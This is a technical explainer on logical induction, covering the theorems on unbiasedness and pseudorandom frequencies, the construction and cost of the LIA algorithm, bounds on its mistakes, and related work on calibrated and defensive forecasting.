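The second property lets a trader detect when a waiting period has ended. A trader waiting for day f(n) can compute f(n) by the time that day arrives, even if it could not have done so on day n.

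For the theorem called Unbiasedness From Feedback, f must also be strictly increasing, and its values f(1), f(2), f(3), … serve as a schedule. The selection rule may give weight only to claims on scheduled days. A program must also be able to settle the claim for day f(n) in a number of steps at most proportional to f(n+1). Garrabrant and colleagues then say that the selection allows good feedback. Under this condition,

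$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \mathrm{Bias}_n = 0.$$

The trader behind this theorem starts with an imaginary dollar and puts a small, fixed fraction of its current wealth at stake each time. If it suspects that prices are too low, it follows these steps:

1. On the scheduled day f(i), it buys shares in that day's claim. The number of shares is ε times its wealth, multiplied by the claim's weight.
2. It waits until day f(i+1). By then a fast program can tell whether the claim is true, so for late claims the market price is already close to 0 or 1.
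3. It sells the shares at that price and uses its new wealth to decide the size of its next purchase.

The trader never has to wait for the deductive process to prove anything, because it sells its shares to the market. It holds shares in only one claim at a time.

In an invented example, a share in each claim costs 50 cents, 60% of the claims are true, and ε is 0.1. The trader buys a tenth of a share in each claim for every dollar it has, so its wealth grows by 5% if the claim is true and shrinks by 5% if the claim is false. After 1,000 claims, one dollar has become $1.05^{600} \times 0.95^{400}$, or about 6,350 dollars. A long series of false claims would then shrink the trader's wealth towards zero but never below it, so the trader can never lose more than its first dollar.

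In general, for some constant C, the trader's wealth before its ith purchase satisfies

$$\log \mathrm{Wealth}_i \;\ge\; \varepsilon \Big(\sum_{j<i} w_{f(j)}\Big)\big(-\mathrm{Bias}_{i-1} - 2\varepsilon\big) - C,$$

where $\mathrm{Bias}_{i-1}$ is the bias over the first i − 1 scheduled claims. Whenever the bias is below −3ε, the logarithm is at least $\varepsilon^2$ times the total weight so far, minus C. If the bias kept returning below −3ε, the wealth would pass every bound at one time or another. That counts as exploitation, even if the trader loses most of the money in between. A logical inductor therefore cannot have a bias that keeps returning to −20 points, or to +20, on claims with good feedback. For Recurring Unbiasedness, by contrast, the bias had to stay on one side of zero before a trader could be sure of a profit.

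Both unbiasedness theorems also cover differences and other bounded linear combinations of claims. Suppose a rule selects pairs of claims in which one is priced 5 percentage points above the other. Given good feedback, the higher-priced claims are true about 5 percentage points more often in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove corresponding results for a logical inductor's estimates of numbers, such as the output of a slow program that always returns a value between 0 and 1.

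### How rare good feedback can be

In many forecasting problems, the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next prediction. A weather forecaster, for example, sees whether it rained today before giving tomorrow's forecast. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves that a predictor with this kind of feedback satisfies a weighted form of calibration on every sequence. In mathematics, however, a reasoner may have to answer millions of similar questions long before it learns the answer to today's.

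Suppose that settling the nth claim takes $2^n$ steps. If the first scheduled day is day 2, its claim takes 4 steps, so the next scheduled day can be day 4. That day's claim takes 16 steps, and the claim for day 16 takes 65,536. The schedule is therefore

$$2,\quad 4,\quad 16,\quad 65{,}536,\quad 2^{65{,}536},\ \dots$$

Four of the first 65,536 claims count under the theorem. The fifth that counts comes on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. The theorem allows a constant factor in the running time, which would shift these numbers but would not slow their growth for long.

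The theorem also applies to schedules that start on other days. For example, starting on day 3 gives 3, 8, 256 and $2^{256}$. But each schedule's average may approach zero at a different rate, so using many schedules doesn't give a guarantee for all the claims taken together.

Exponential time is a natural example, but much slower growth has a similar effect. If settling the nth claim took $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, which is only slightly more than polynomial, the schedule could be 4, 16, 65,536 and then $2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits. Feedback is plentiful only when a program can settle the claims in polynomial time. Feedback is then unnecessary, because a logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n already tends to 0 or 1, whichever is correct.

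### Claims that look random

Unbiasedness constrains averages, but the question about the digits of π concerns individual prices. A theorem called Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies answers it for claims that no efficient rule can sort. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence pseudorandom with frequency p if every permitted selection rule finds the same long-run frequency of truth:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} = p \quad\text{for every permitted } w.$$

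For such a sequence, the price itself converges:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = p.$$

Provability Induction is the case p = 1, since every selection from a list of theorems consists entirely of true claims.

If no permitted rule can select a subset of the claims "digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7" in which 7s are more or less common than 10%, a logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n tends to 10%. The example needs digits this remote because a fast program can compute digit number n itself by day n, so the price for "digit number n is a 7" tends to 0 or 1.

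The trader behind this theorem buys claims that are too cheap. If p is 10% and the price keeps falling to 8 cents, it buys at those low prices and collects a dollar on about a tenth of its shares. Like the trader behind Provability Induction, it never holds more than one unsettled share in total. In symbols, the amount it buys on day n is

$$x_n = \beta_n \cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\varepsilon/2}\big(\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) < p - \varepsilon/2\big), \qquad \beta_n = 1 - (\text{shares not yet known to be settled}).$$

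The second factor in $x_n$ is 0 when the price is at least p − ε/2, 1 when it is at most p − ε, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. Every claim is decidable, so old purchases eventually settle and free up the trader's allowance. So if the price falls below p − ε infinitely often, the trader buys an infinite total amount.

The trader's purchases $x_1, x_2, \dots$ form a permitted selection rule because a fast program can compute them, they depend continuously on prices, and their total is infinite. By the definition of pseudorandomness, a fraction p of the shares the trader buys must therefore pay out in the long run. The market cannot underprice only false claims, because its prices could then be used to pick out false claims, and the sequence would not be pseudorandom.

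Each share costs at most p − ε/2 and pays p on average. For all large enough n, the trader's net worth in every world still open on day n is then at least

$$-1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\sum_{i\le n} x_i,$$

where the −1 covers its unsettled share. This grows without bound, so the trader would exploit the market. A similar trader that sells expensive claims prevents the price from staying above p.

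The assumption is easy to justify for truly random claims, because a sequence of claims whose truth was decided by tossing a weighted coin would be pseudorandom with probability 1. For the digits of π, the assumption is unproven. It is also strong, because it must hold for every rule, including those that use the inductor's own prices. The theorem shows only that 10% is the right price if the digits are unpredictable.

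### How a logical inductor prices the clusters

This definition of pseudorandomness excludes the clusters. Under the rule that selects every claim, their frequency of truth swings forever instead of converging. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger version, Learning Varied Pseudorandom Frequencies, in which only patient selection rules count. Given a deferral function f, a rule is f-patient if for some constant C

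$$\sum_{i=n}^{f(n)} w_i \le C \quad\text{for every } n.$$

A patient rule can't put a large total weight on claims that come close together. Choosing f(n) = 10n is enough for every group to fit between some n and f(n). The third group, for instance, runs from claim 12 to claim 111, so it lies between n = 12 and f(n) = 120. A patient rule therefore gives each group a total weight of at most C, however many claims the group contains.

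One patient rule gives each group a total weight of 1, divided equally among its claims. With alternating groups, the weighted frequency of truth at the end of each group is 1/1, 1/2, 2/3, 2/4, 3/5 and so on, which converges to 50%. Equal weights for all claims gave 100%, 9%, 91%, 9% and 91%. For groups that switch as unpredictably as coin tosses, every patient rule gives a long-run frequency of 50%, because no group can dominate the average.

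The stronger theorem also lets the correct probability change from claim to claim. Let $p_1, p_2, \dots$ be probabilities that a fast program can write down, possibly as a continuous function of past prices. If, for some deferral function f, every permitted f-patient rule satisfies

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\big(p_i - \mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)\big)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} = 0,$$

then $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) - p_n$ tends to 0. A list might alternate, for example, between claims that a remote digit of π is a 7 and claims that a remote digit is even. If nothing better than these base rates is available, the prices come to alternate between 10% and 50%. The theorem also has one-sided versions. If the claims are true at least as often as $p_n$ suggests under every patient rule, the prices are eventually no lower than $p_n$, up to a vanishing error.

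For the clusters, every $p_n$ is 50%, so the price of the nth claim on day n tends to 50% if the digits are as unpredictable as they seem. The trader that enforces this is also patient. Suppose the price of late claims kept falling to 45 cents. A trader that bought a full share of every claim at that price could buy a billion shares in one group and lose 450 million dollars if the group were false. The patient trader buys at most one share in total, then waits until those claims have settled and the deferral period f has passed before buying more. This spreads its purchases over many groups, about half of them true, so in the long run it gains at least 5 cents per share, and its possible loss stays bounded.

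A logical inductor can thus price claims correctly, near 50%, on almost every late day and still look badly calibrated on most of those days, because the running frequency of truth keeps swinging far above and below 50%.

The theorems differ mainly in what they assume about the claims and the way a rule selects them:

| Theorem | Assumption | Conclusion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring Calibration | Prices enter the band from a to b with infinite total weight | The frequency of truth in the band has a limit point between a and b, and any limit lies there | Whether a fast rule could separate the true claims in the band from the false ones |
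| Recurring Unbiasedness | A fast rule, continuous in prices, selects claims with infinite total weight | The bias has 0 as a limit point, and any limit is 0 | How far apart the good days are, and how large the bias is between them |
| Unbiasedness From Feedback | The same, and a program can settle each selected claim by about the next scheduled day | The bias converges to 0 | The bias on claims outside the schedule, which may be nearly all of them |
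| Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies | Every permitted rule finds the same frequency p | The price of the nth claim on day n tends to p | Whether a given sequence, such as remote digits of π, is pseudorandom |
| Learning Varied Pseudorandom Frequencies | For some deferral function f, the probabilities $p_n$ match the truth on average under every permitted f-patient rule | The price of the nth claim on day n approaches $p_n$ | Whether such probabilities exist for a given sequence, and how good the running record looks |

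## Why the guarantees constrain no particular day

All the theorems on learning and calibration describe prices on sufficiently late days, but none of them gives the day when this period begins. A market can satisfy the logical induction criterion despite any finite stretch of bad prices. Computability theory rules out a general deadline by which theorems must have high prices. LIA adds further delays because Garrabrant and colleagues designed it for clear proofs rather than speed. Better engineering could reduce only these added delays.

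### Replacing the prices of finitely many days

A logical inductor remains one after someone changes its prices on finitely many days. By the theorem Closure under Finite Perturbations, either the original and altered markets are both logical inductors relative to the same deductive process, or neither is. The only other condition is that both markets have computable rational prices between 0 and 1.

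To prove it, suppose that the two markets agree from day N onwards and that some trader exploits the first. The same trader may fail against the second, because its later orders can depend on early prices. For example, it might buy a number of shares of φ each day equal to φ's price in dollars on day 1. If that price was 50 cents in the first market and zero in the second, the trader buys half a share a day in the first and none in the second.

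The repaired trader carries a table of the first market's prices before day N and uses them wherever the original trader's orders refer to those days. A finite table is enough for LIA, which gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences each day. From day N onwards, the repaired trader places the same orders in the second market as the original placed in the first, at the same prices. Their net worths therefore differ by at most a fixed amount, so if the original trader exploits the first market, the repaired one exploits the second.

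No finite record of prices can show whether a market is a logical inductor. Any finite list of belief states could be the opening of one, since LIA still satisfies the criterion if its first belief states are replaced with the list. A market that has priced every theorem at 0 for a million days may therefore still be a logical inductor. Even after a million days of excellent prices, a market could fail the criterion by pricing "1+1=2" at 50 cents on every later day.

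The theorem does not extend to infinitely many altered days, even if those days are very rare. Suppose someone resets LIA's price for "1+1=2" to 0 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. This changes only seven of the first million days. But a trader that buys one share at that price on each of those days gains a dollar every time, so it exploits the altered market.

### No computable deadline for theorems

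The price of every theorem tends to 1, so for each theorem φ and each ε > 0 there is a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. Let f(φ, ε) be any function that gives such a day whenever φ is a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can compute f. This holds for every logical inductor over a consistent theory that can represent computable functions, such as Peano arithmetic.

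Suppose that a program could compute f. To find out whether a sentence φ is provable, one could run two searches side by side:

- Look for a proof of φ.
- Look for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which φ costs at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds. The search through prices must fail, because a price that low would mean the deadline had been missed.

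If φ is not a theorem, there is no proof to find, but a logical inductor's price for φ converges to a limit below 1. For a large enough b, that limit is below 1 − 1/b, so φ's price stays below that bound from some day on and the search through prices succeeds. One of the two searches would therefore always end and show whether φ is provable. No program can decide this for every sentence, so no program can compute f.

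Moving a deadline later never invalidates it, so the result also rules out very generous deadlines. Suppose a sentence with L symbols has until day Ack(L + b, L + b), where Ack is the Ackermann function, to reach a price above 1 − 1/b. For some theorem and some b, the price is still at or below 1 − 1/b on some day after the deadline.

Ordinary proof search has the same limitation. If a program could compute an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof, it could check every proof up to that length and so decide whether any sentence is provable, which no program can do. The result therefore doesn't show that logical inductors are slower than theorem provers. It also concerns all theorems at once, so a particular logical inductor might still have a computable deadline for a particular sequence, such as the claims that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2.

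### Why a market must not be certain too soon

A logical inductor's limiting prices are not computable either. If a program could calculate $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)$ to any desired accuracy, it could search for a proof of φ while computing the limiting price more and more accurately, and stop when it found a proof or confirmed that the price is below 1. One of these would eventually happen, so the program would again decide whether φ is provable.

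Even if someone could supply the limiting prices, a market that posted them every day would not satisfy the criterion. It would price every theorem at 1 from the start. It would also price "prg(n) = 3" at 0 for every n, because prg outputs only 0, 1 or 2, which makes the claim refutable. Suppose, as before, that the deductive process can rule the claim out only by running prg on input n, which it finishes long after day n.

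On each day n, a trader can take n free shares in "prg(n) = 3". It pays nothing, so its net worth never falls below zero. In some world still open on day n, its new shares are worth n dollars, so its plausible net worth has no upper bound. The trader therefore exploits the market, even though it never receives any money and every share eventually becomes worthless.

The same trader limits how fast a real logical inductor can become certain. If "prg(n) = 3" always cost less than $1/n^3$ dollars on day n, buying n shares each day would cost less than $1/n^2$ dollars a day, or less than $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ dollars in total. The trader would again have limited losses and unlimited possible gains. A logical inductor must therefore price these false claims at $1/n^3$ dollars or more on infinitely many days. This minimum is only a billionth of a dollar on day 1,000, but it means the criterion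 requires some delay before certainty.

### How LIA builds its pool of traders

Garrabrant and colleagues built LIA from three subroutines. Budgeter limits each trader's losses, TradingFirm combines the traders into one pool, and MarketMaker finds prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing.

TradingFirm uses a list that must contain every efficiently computable trader. No general method can identify which programs run in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial p that has whole-number coefficients. On day n, the trader for a given pair runs its program for at most p(n) steps. If the program has not produced a valid order by then, the trader does nothing that day. Every trader on the list is therefore efficient, and every efficient trader appears at least once.

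Some of these traders would run up unlimited debts, which could hide another trader's profits if the pool simply added them together. Budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars. Write $T_n$ for the trader's order on day n and $H_{n-1}$ for everything it has bought and sold before. If an earlier day had an open world in which the trader was b dollars or more down, Budgeter cancels all its later orders. Otherwise it multiplies today's order by

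$$\inf_{\mathbb{W}\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n)} \frac{1}{\max\left(1,\ \dfrac{-\mathbb{W}(T_n)}{b+\mathbb{W}(H_{n-1})}\right)}.$$

The denominator $b+\mathbb{W}(H_{n-1})$ is the money the trader has left in world $\mathbb{W}$, and $-\mathbb{W}(T_n)$ is what today's order would lose there. Suppose the budget is two dollars and the trader is already 1.50 dollars down in the worst open world. If today's order would lose two more dollars in that world, Budgeter cuts the order to a quarter, so that it loses only the remaining 50 cents. The unreduced trades would have left the trader 3.50 dollars down, so Budgeter cancels all the trader's orders from the next day on. In general, Budgeter leaves a trader's orders unchanged until one would use up the budget, then reduces that order and cancels all later ones.

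A good trader may need to risk more than two dollars before it makes a profit, and there is no way to tell in advance how much. TradingFirm therefore includes a copy of every trader with every whole-number budget. It gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, so the pool's order on day n is

$$F_n = \sum_{k\le n}\ \sum_{b\ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, B^{k,b}_n,$$

where $B^{k,b}_n$ is that copy's order. Trader k joins only on day k, which keeps the number of different traders finite on any day. The number of budgets is infinite, but the trades made so far can't lose more than some computable amount. All budgets above that amount leave the trader's orders unchanged, so TradingFirm can combine them into a single term.

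The weights also limit the pool's losses. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, so the pool can never be more than

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1} b\,2^{-k-b} = 2$$

dollars down in any open world. If any efficient trader exploited the market, so would its copy with a large enough budget. The pool holds a fixed fraction of that copy and loses at most two dollars on all the others, so the pool would exploit the market too. To make a logical inductor, it is therefore enough to set prices that the pool cannot exploit.

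### How LIA finds prices

MarketMaker uses a rule that adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the pool would buy at the current prices, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that adding shares to prices is odd, but the rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool makes no trade in a sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, so it can't make a profit in any world.

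In an invented example with one sentence, the pool buys $1-2p^2$ shares at price $p$, with a negative number meaning that it sells. It buys when the price is low, sells when the price is high, and does neither at $p = 1/\sqrt2$, about 70.71 cents. If the pool instead bought $2-p$ shares, it would buy at every price. The adjustment rule would then push the price up to a dollar, where the pool would buy one share and couldn't profit from it.

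LIA's prices must be rational, so MarketMaker accepts any rational prices at which the pool's order for day $n$ gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. Suppose the pool buys $1-2p^2$ shares of a sentence when the price is $p$ dollars. The order is zero only at $p = 1/\sqrt2$, which is irrational. At 71 cents, the pool gains about 0.58 cents if the sentence is false, and at 70 cents, it gains 0.6 cents if the sentence is true. Both prices are within the day 7 tolerance of about 0.78 cents, but no price in whole cents is within the day 8 tolerance of 0.39 cents. A price of 70.7 cents works through day 13.

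The permitted gains never total more than a dollar, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1. This limits the pool's possible gains, so neither the pool nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

MarketMaker sets nonzero prices only for sentences that appear in the pool's order for the day. Every other sentence gets a price of 0, even if it is a theorem, and so does its negation if the pool doesn't trade that either. On day 1 the pool contains only one trader, so only the sentences in that trader's order can have nonzero prices in LIA.

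### What the price search costs

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist but doesn't provide a way to find them. MarketMaker tests possible belief states one by one until it finds one that is accurate enough. Each test must cover every way of assigning "true" and "false" to the sentences that appear in the pool's order.

Suppose the pool trades 20 sentences and MarketMaker considers only prices in whole percentage points. Each sentence has 101 possible prices, so there are $101^{20}$, or about $1.2\times10^{40}$, belief states. Testing one of them can require checking $2^{20}$, or about a million, truth assignments, so testing them all would take about $1.3\times10^{46}$ checks. A computer that performed a billion billion checks a second would need about $4\times10^{20}$ years, or roughly 30 billion times the age of the universe.

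The search may find suitable prices before it has covered the whole grid, but steps of a percentage point soon become too coarse. The tolerance on day 20 is about a millionth, and with prices in steps of that size, twenty sentences have about $10^{120}$ belief states. The number of sentences can also grow as more traders join the pool.

Other steps besides the price search also take a lot of computation. On day n, TradingFirm has to run n programs, some of which may have step limits such as $n^{1000}$. Budgeter has to check the past and present trades of every copy of a trader against the truth assignments consistent with the theorems released so far. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time for LIA, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers, which they do not specify.

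### How many bets LIA can lose

The construction also limits how much money any one trader can make, and so how often LIA can repeat a mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state the following bound as a theorem, but it follows from two inequalities in their proof. Let V be the net worth of the copy of trader k with budget b, in some world open on some day. MarketMaker's tolerances keep the pool's total gain below one dollar. The pool's gain is at least $2^{-k-b}\,V$ minus the two dollars that the other copies can lose. Therefore

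$$2^{-k-b}\,V - 2 < 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V < 3\times 2^{k+b}.$$

The trader behind Provability Induction buys one share in a theorem priced below 90 cents and waits for it to settle before buying another. If this trader is number 100 on the list, makes its first purchase on day 100 or later, and has a budget of two dollars, which is more than it needs, then its total gain is less than $3\times2^{102}$, or about $1.5\times10^{31}$ dollars. Each settled bet earns the trader at least 10 cents, so LIA can lose up to about $1.5\times10^{32}$ of these bets without violating the bound.

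Much of this number comes from the weights. Any positive weights would do, as long as the pool's possible loss remains finite. The factor $2^{-k}$ could be replaced by $1/(k(k+1))$, which also adds up to 1 over all k. The pool could still lose at most two dollars, and the limit on a trader's gain would become $3k(k+1)\,2^b$. For a budget of two dollars, the limits on the number of settled 10-cent bets are as follows:

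| Trader's number k | Limit with LIA's weights | Limit with weights based on 1/(k(k+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 240 |
| 10 | 122,880 | 13,200 |
| 100 | 1.5 × 10³² | 1.2 million |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰³ | 120 million |

A trader that reinvests its profits gives a much better bound, even with LIA's own weights. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose the traders in their proof sketches for ease of proof and that a cleverer trader could profit faster. Suppose that a trader starts with an imaginary dollar and stakes its whole wealth each time it finds a theorem for less than 90 cents. All its bets eventually succeed, and each multiplies its wealth by at least 1/0.9. It can never lose more than its first dollar, so a two-dollar budget is enough. After m settled bets, its profit is at least $(1/0.9)^m - 1$ dollars. If it is trader 100, this must be less than $3\times2^{102}$, so

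$$m < \frac{\ln\left(1+3\times2^{102}\right)}{\ln(1/0.9)} \approx 681.$$

The limit on LIA's mistakes has fallen from $10^{32}$ to below 700, without any change to LIA. The larger number reflects how slowly the original trader increases its bets, and is a poor guide to how often LIA would be wrong.

Even so, a limit of 681 bets doesn't limit the number of days, because the trader may have to wait a very long time for each bet to settle. The limit also excludes the theorems that LIA underprices during those waits. If claims take exponentially long to settle, the trader's chances to bet are as rare as the scheduled days in Unbiasedness From Feedback, and a limit of 681 bets is no more practical than one of $10^{32}$.

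A useful trader's number would probably also be much larger than 100. If the list puts shorter programs first, a program of 100 bits, about as long as twelve characters of text, could have a number near $10^{30}$. It would not join the pool until about day $10^{30}$, and its weight would then be about $2^{-10^{30}}$. A designer who knows which pattern matters can put the right trader first, but only a few traders can be near the front of the list.

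Weighting programs by length would help with this. If each program of L bits had weight $2^{-L}$, and no program were the beginning of another, the weights would still add up to at most 1. The reinvesting trader's limit would then be roughly 6.6 settled bets per bit, or about 6,600 for a program of 1,000 bits. Similar bounds appear in online learning, where a forecaster competes with a class of programs.

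Longer programs would still have to join later. LIA could add them earlier, for instance by adding all programs of L bits on day L, but it would then have to run about $2^L$ programs that day. Garrabrant and colleagues expect every logical inductor to face some trade-off between how long it takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices take to converge. They leave the size of this trade-off as an open problem.

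### Stronger traders on rarer days

A "day" is only a step in the sequence of prices, so how much a day's prices achieve depends on how one numbers the days. From any logical inductor, one can make a new market by keeping only the prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day $2^{2^n}$, and renumbering those days 1, 2, 3 and so on. If one does the same with the deductive process, even a trader allowed exponential time cannot exploit the new market.

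Suppose some exponential-time trader could exploit the market whose prices on day $n$ are the original market's prices on day $2^{2^n}$. An ordinary trader could make the same trades in the original market on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, and do nothing on the other days. It would have enough time because these days are so far apart. For example, if the exponential-time trader needs $2^{n^3}$ steps for its $n$th order, its tenth order takes $2^{1000}$ steps. The ordinary trader places that order on day $2^{1024}$, so it needs fewer steps than the day number. In general, $2^{n^c}$ is at most a polynomial in $2^{2^n}$ for any constant $c$. The ordinary trader would therefore be efficient and would exploit the original market, which contradicts the assumption that this market is a logical inductor.

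A logical inductor defined using polynomial-time traders still learns patterns that take exponential time to find, but for those patterns the guarantee covers only a very sparse set of days.

A market could resist exploitation by all exponential-time traders on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, yet set arbitrary prices on every other day. Those prices need not converge. A guarantee for a sparse set of days therefore gives no protection to someone who needs an answer on day 1,000.

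### Programs and small markets

LIA has a full Python implementation, written to explain the theory. The program takes sentences one at a time and after each one returns a finite list of sentences with their probabilities. It builds its trading formulas from constants and past prices using sums, products, maxima and reciprocals. It is useful for checking how the parts fit together, but it is extremely inefficient.

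In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed testing a more modest design:

1. Choose a limited domain of reasoning.
2. Choose a collection of traders that run in constant or linear time.
3. Use a standard approximation method, such as gradient descent, to find prices at which the traders' combined orders are nearly stable.
4. See whether the prices learn to respect logical patterns in that domain.

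Gradient descent improves a list of numbers by many small adjustments, so it would avoid the search through a grid of belief states. Prediction methods that combine many simple models inspired the proposal. The ideal method of this kind, which combines all computable predictors, is uncomputable, but practical versions often predict well. Garrabrant and colleagues thought small markets might likewise manage logical uncertainty well, but left this as an empirical question.

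A market with slower or fewer traders would lose some of logical induction's guarantees, because it would no longer have to learn every pattern that a polynomial-time program can find, but the bound on losing bets would become much more useful. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 traders, all present from the first day, each with a budget of two dollars and a weight of one thousandth. If the pool can gain at most one dollar in total, no trader can gain more than 3,000 dollars. A trader that reinvests in underpriced theorems, as above, could win at most about 76 bets at prices below 90 cents.

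The prices could also be much less accurate than LIA's. If they allowed the pool to gain up to a tenth of a cent each day for 10,000 days, the pool could gain ten dollars in total, and each trader at most 12,000 dollars. The limit for the reinvesting trader would rise only from about 76 bets to about 89.

These figures assume that the approximation method finds prices of the stated accuracy every day, which gradient descent does not guarantee. They also don't cover patterns that none of the 1,000 traders can detect. How well such a market predicts would depend largely on whether its designers chose traders that suit the domain.

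## Proofs about forecasters that run in reasonable time

A forecaster can be provably calibrated within a stated number of rounds, with modest computation, if it receives each outcome before making the next forecast. On each of $T$ rounds, it assigns a probability $p_t$ to a claim, then receives the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The theorems assume nothing about where the outcomes come from and hold even if an adversary who knows the forecaster's program chooses them. Mathematical claims that can be settled quickly fit this setting. A logical inductor, however, may have to assign probabilities to millions of claims before it receives the first outcome.

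### Randomised forecasts and continuous tests

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who starts with a probability distribution over all sequences of outcomes, and updates it by Bayes's rule, will be calibrated with probability 1 according to that distribution. This gives little assurance if the distribution is wrong. Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, credit Oakes and Dawid with showing in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. An adversary can make any such forecaster miscalibrated by making each claim true if its forecast is below 50% and false otherwise. The sentence χ, which is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, creates the same problem for a market.

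Foster and Vohra found a way out in 1998. The forecaster draws each forecast at random and hides it until the adversary has chosen the outcome. Their later survey, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof that this works. If the forecaster knew the adversary's randomised strategy, it could stay well calibrated by working out the chance that each claim is true and rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. By the minimax theorem for finite zero-sum games, some randomised strategy does equally well without knowing the adversary's. The proof doesn't provide a usable algorithm, because the forecaster has $(k+1)^{2^t-1}$ pure strategies over t rounds. With forecasts in tenths and ten rounds, this is about $10^{1065}$.

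Kakade and Foster instead kept the forecasts deterministic and restricted the tests. A test gives each forecast p a weight w(p) and measures the average of $w(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$. If w changes only gradually with p, one deterministic rule drives this average to zero for every such test, on every sequence. Kakade and Foster call this weak calibration. The theorems about logical inductors likewise use price bands whose weights change gradually at the edges.

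A small amount of randomness turns weak calibration into ordinary calibration. In Kakade and Foster's example, someone rounding a forecast of 0.8606 to two decimal places uses 0.87 with probability 6% and 0.86 otherwise. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derived randomised forecasting from continuous forecasting in general, by smoothing sharp tests to make them continuous. For yes/no outcomes, the forecaster never needs to randomise between more than two values.

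### Defensive forecasting for yes/no claims

*Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, turns continuous tests into a simple algorithm. Before each forecast, a gambler states how many shares S(p) they would buy at every possible price p. If the forecaster then announces p and the outcome is y, the gambler gains $S(p)(y-p)$. If S is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent a gain. It announces a price at which S(p) = 0 if there is one, 1 if S is positive everywhere, and 0 if S is negative everywhere. LIA's MarketMaker sets the price of a single sentence on the same principle.

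To get calibrated forecasts, we need a gambler who would profit from miscalibration. The following version uses tent-shaped tests, where Vovk and colleagues used bell curves:

1. Choose evenly spaced centres between 0 and 1. The test $I_j$ gives weight 1 to forecasts at the jth centre, and the weight falls steadily to 0 at the neighbouring centres. The weights at any forecast therefore add up to 1.
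2. Keep a running error for each test, $E_j = \sum_{i<n} I_j(p_i)(y_i-p_i)$. A positive error means that forecasts near that centre have been too low.
3. On round n, let the gambler's order be $S_n(p) = \sum_j E_j\, I_j(p)$.
4. Announce a price at which the order is zero, or 0 or 1 as above. Repeatedly halving the interval finds such a price, and ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth.
5. Observe the outcome and update the errors.

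In an invented run with centres at 0%, 50% and 100%, the first four rounds might go as follows:

| Round | Errors at 0%, 50% and 100% | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 50% (any forecast would do) | True |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 100% (0% would also do) | False |
| 3 | 0, 0.5, −1 | 67% | True |
| 4 | 0, 0.72, −0.89 | 72% | |

On round 3, a forecast of two thirds gives the 50% test a weight of 2/3 and the 100% test a weight of 1/3. The order is then 0.5 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 0.

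A finite-time guarantee follows from the sum of the squared errors. On each round it changes by

$$2\,S_n(p_n)(y_n-p_n) + (y_n-p_n)^2\sum_j I_j(p_n)^2.$$

The first term is never positive, because the gambler cannot gain, and the second is at most 1. After $T$ rounds the squared errors add up to at most $T$, so no single error exceeds $\sqrt T$. After 10,000 rounds, each error is at most 100, or 1% a round. With eleven tests, the absolute errors add up to at most $\sqrt{11\times10{,}000}\approx 332$, or 3.3% a round. These figures assume exact zeros, but halving the interval further makes the discrepancy as small as one likes. The run takes roughly a million multiplications.

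Against Dawid's adversary, the forecasts converge to 50%. Claims with forecasts just below 50% are still all true, and those with forecasts just above 50% are all false. But the tests can't separate the two groups, and neither can an observer who reads the forecasts with finite precision.

Vovk and colleagues also tried the bell-curve version on simulated data. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the frequency of 1s so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change and rose after the second, but levelled off for a while around 50%.

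### How fast ordinary calibration error can grow

Without the smoothing, the usual measure of calibration error adds up the gaps separately for each forecast value:

$$\mathrm{CalErr}_T = \sum_p \Big|\sum_{t\le T:\ p_t=p} (p-y_t)\Big|.$$

Foster and Vohra's 1998 result keeps the expected error over T rounds to the order of $T^{2/3}$. Zhang (2026) explains the exponent in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*. With m possible forecasts, rounding adds at most about T/m to the error, and controlling the separate errors for each forecast adds about $\sqrt{mT}$. These two terms balance when m is near $T^{1/3}$, where each is about $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 rounds would call for about 22 possible forecasts and give an error of around 464, an average of 0.046 per round.

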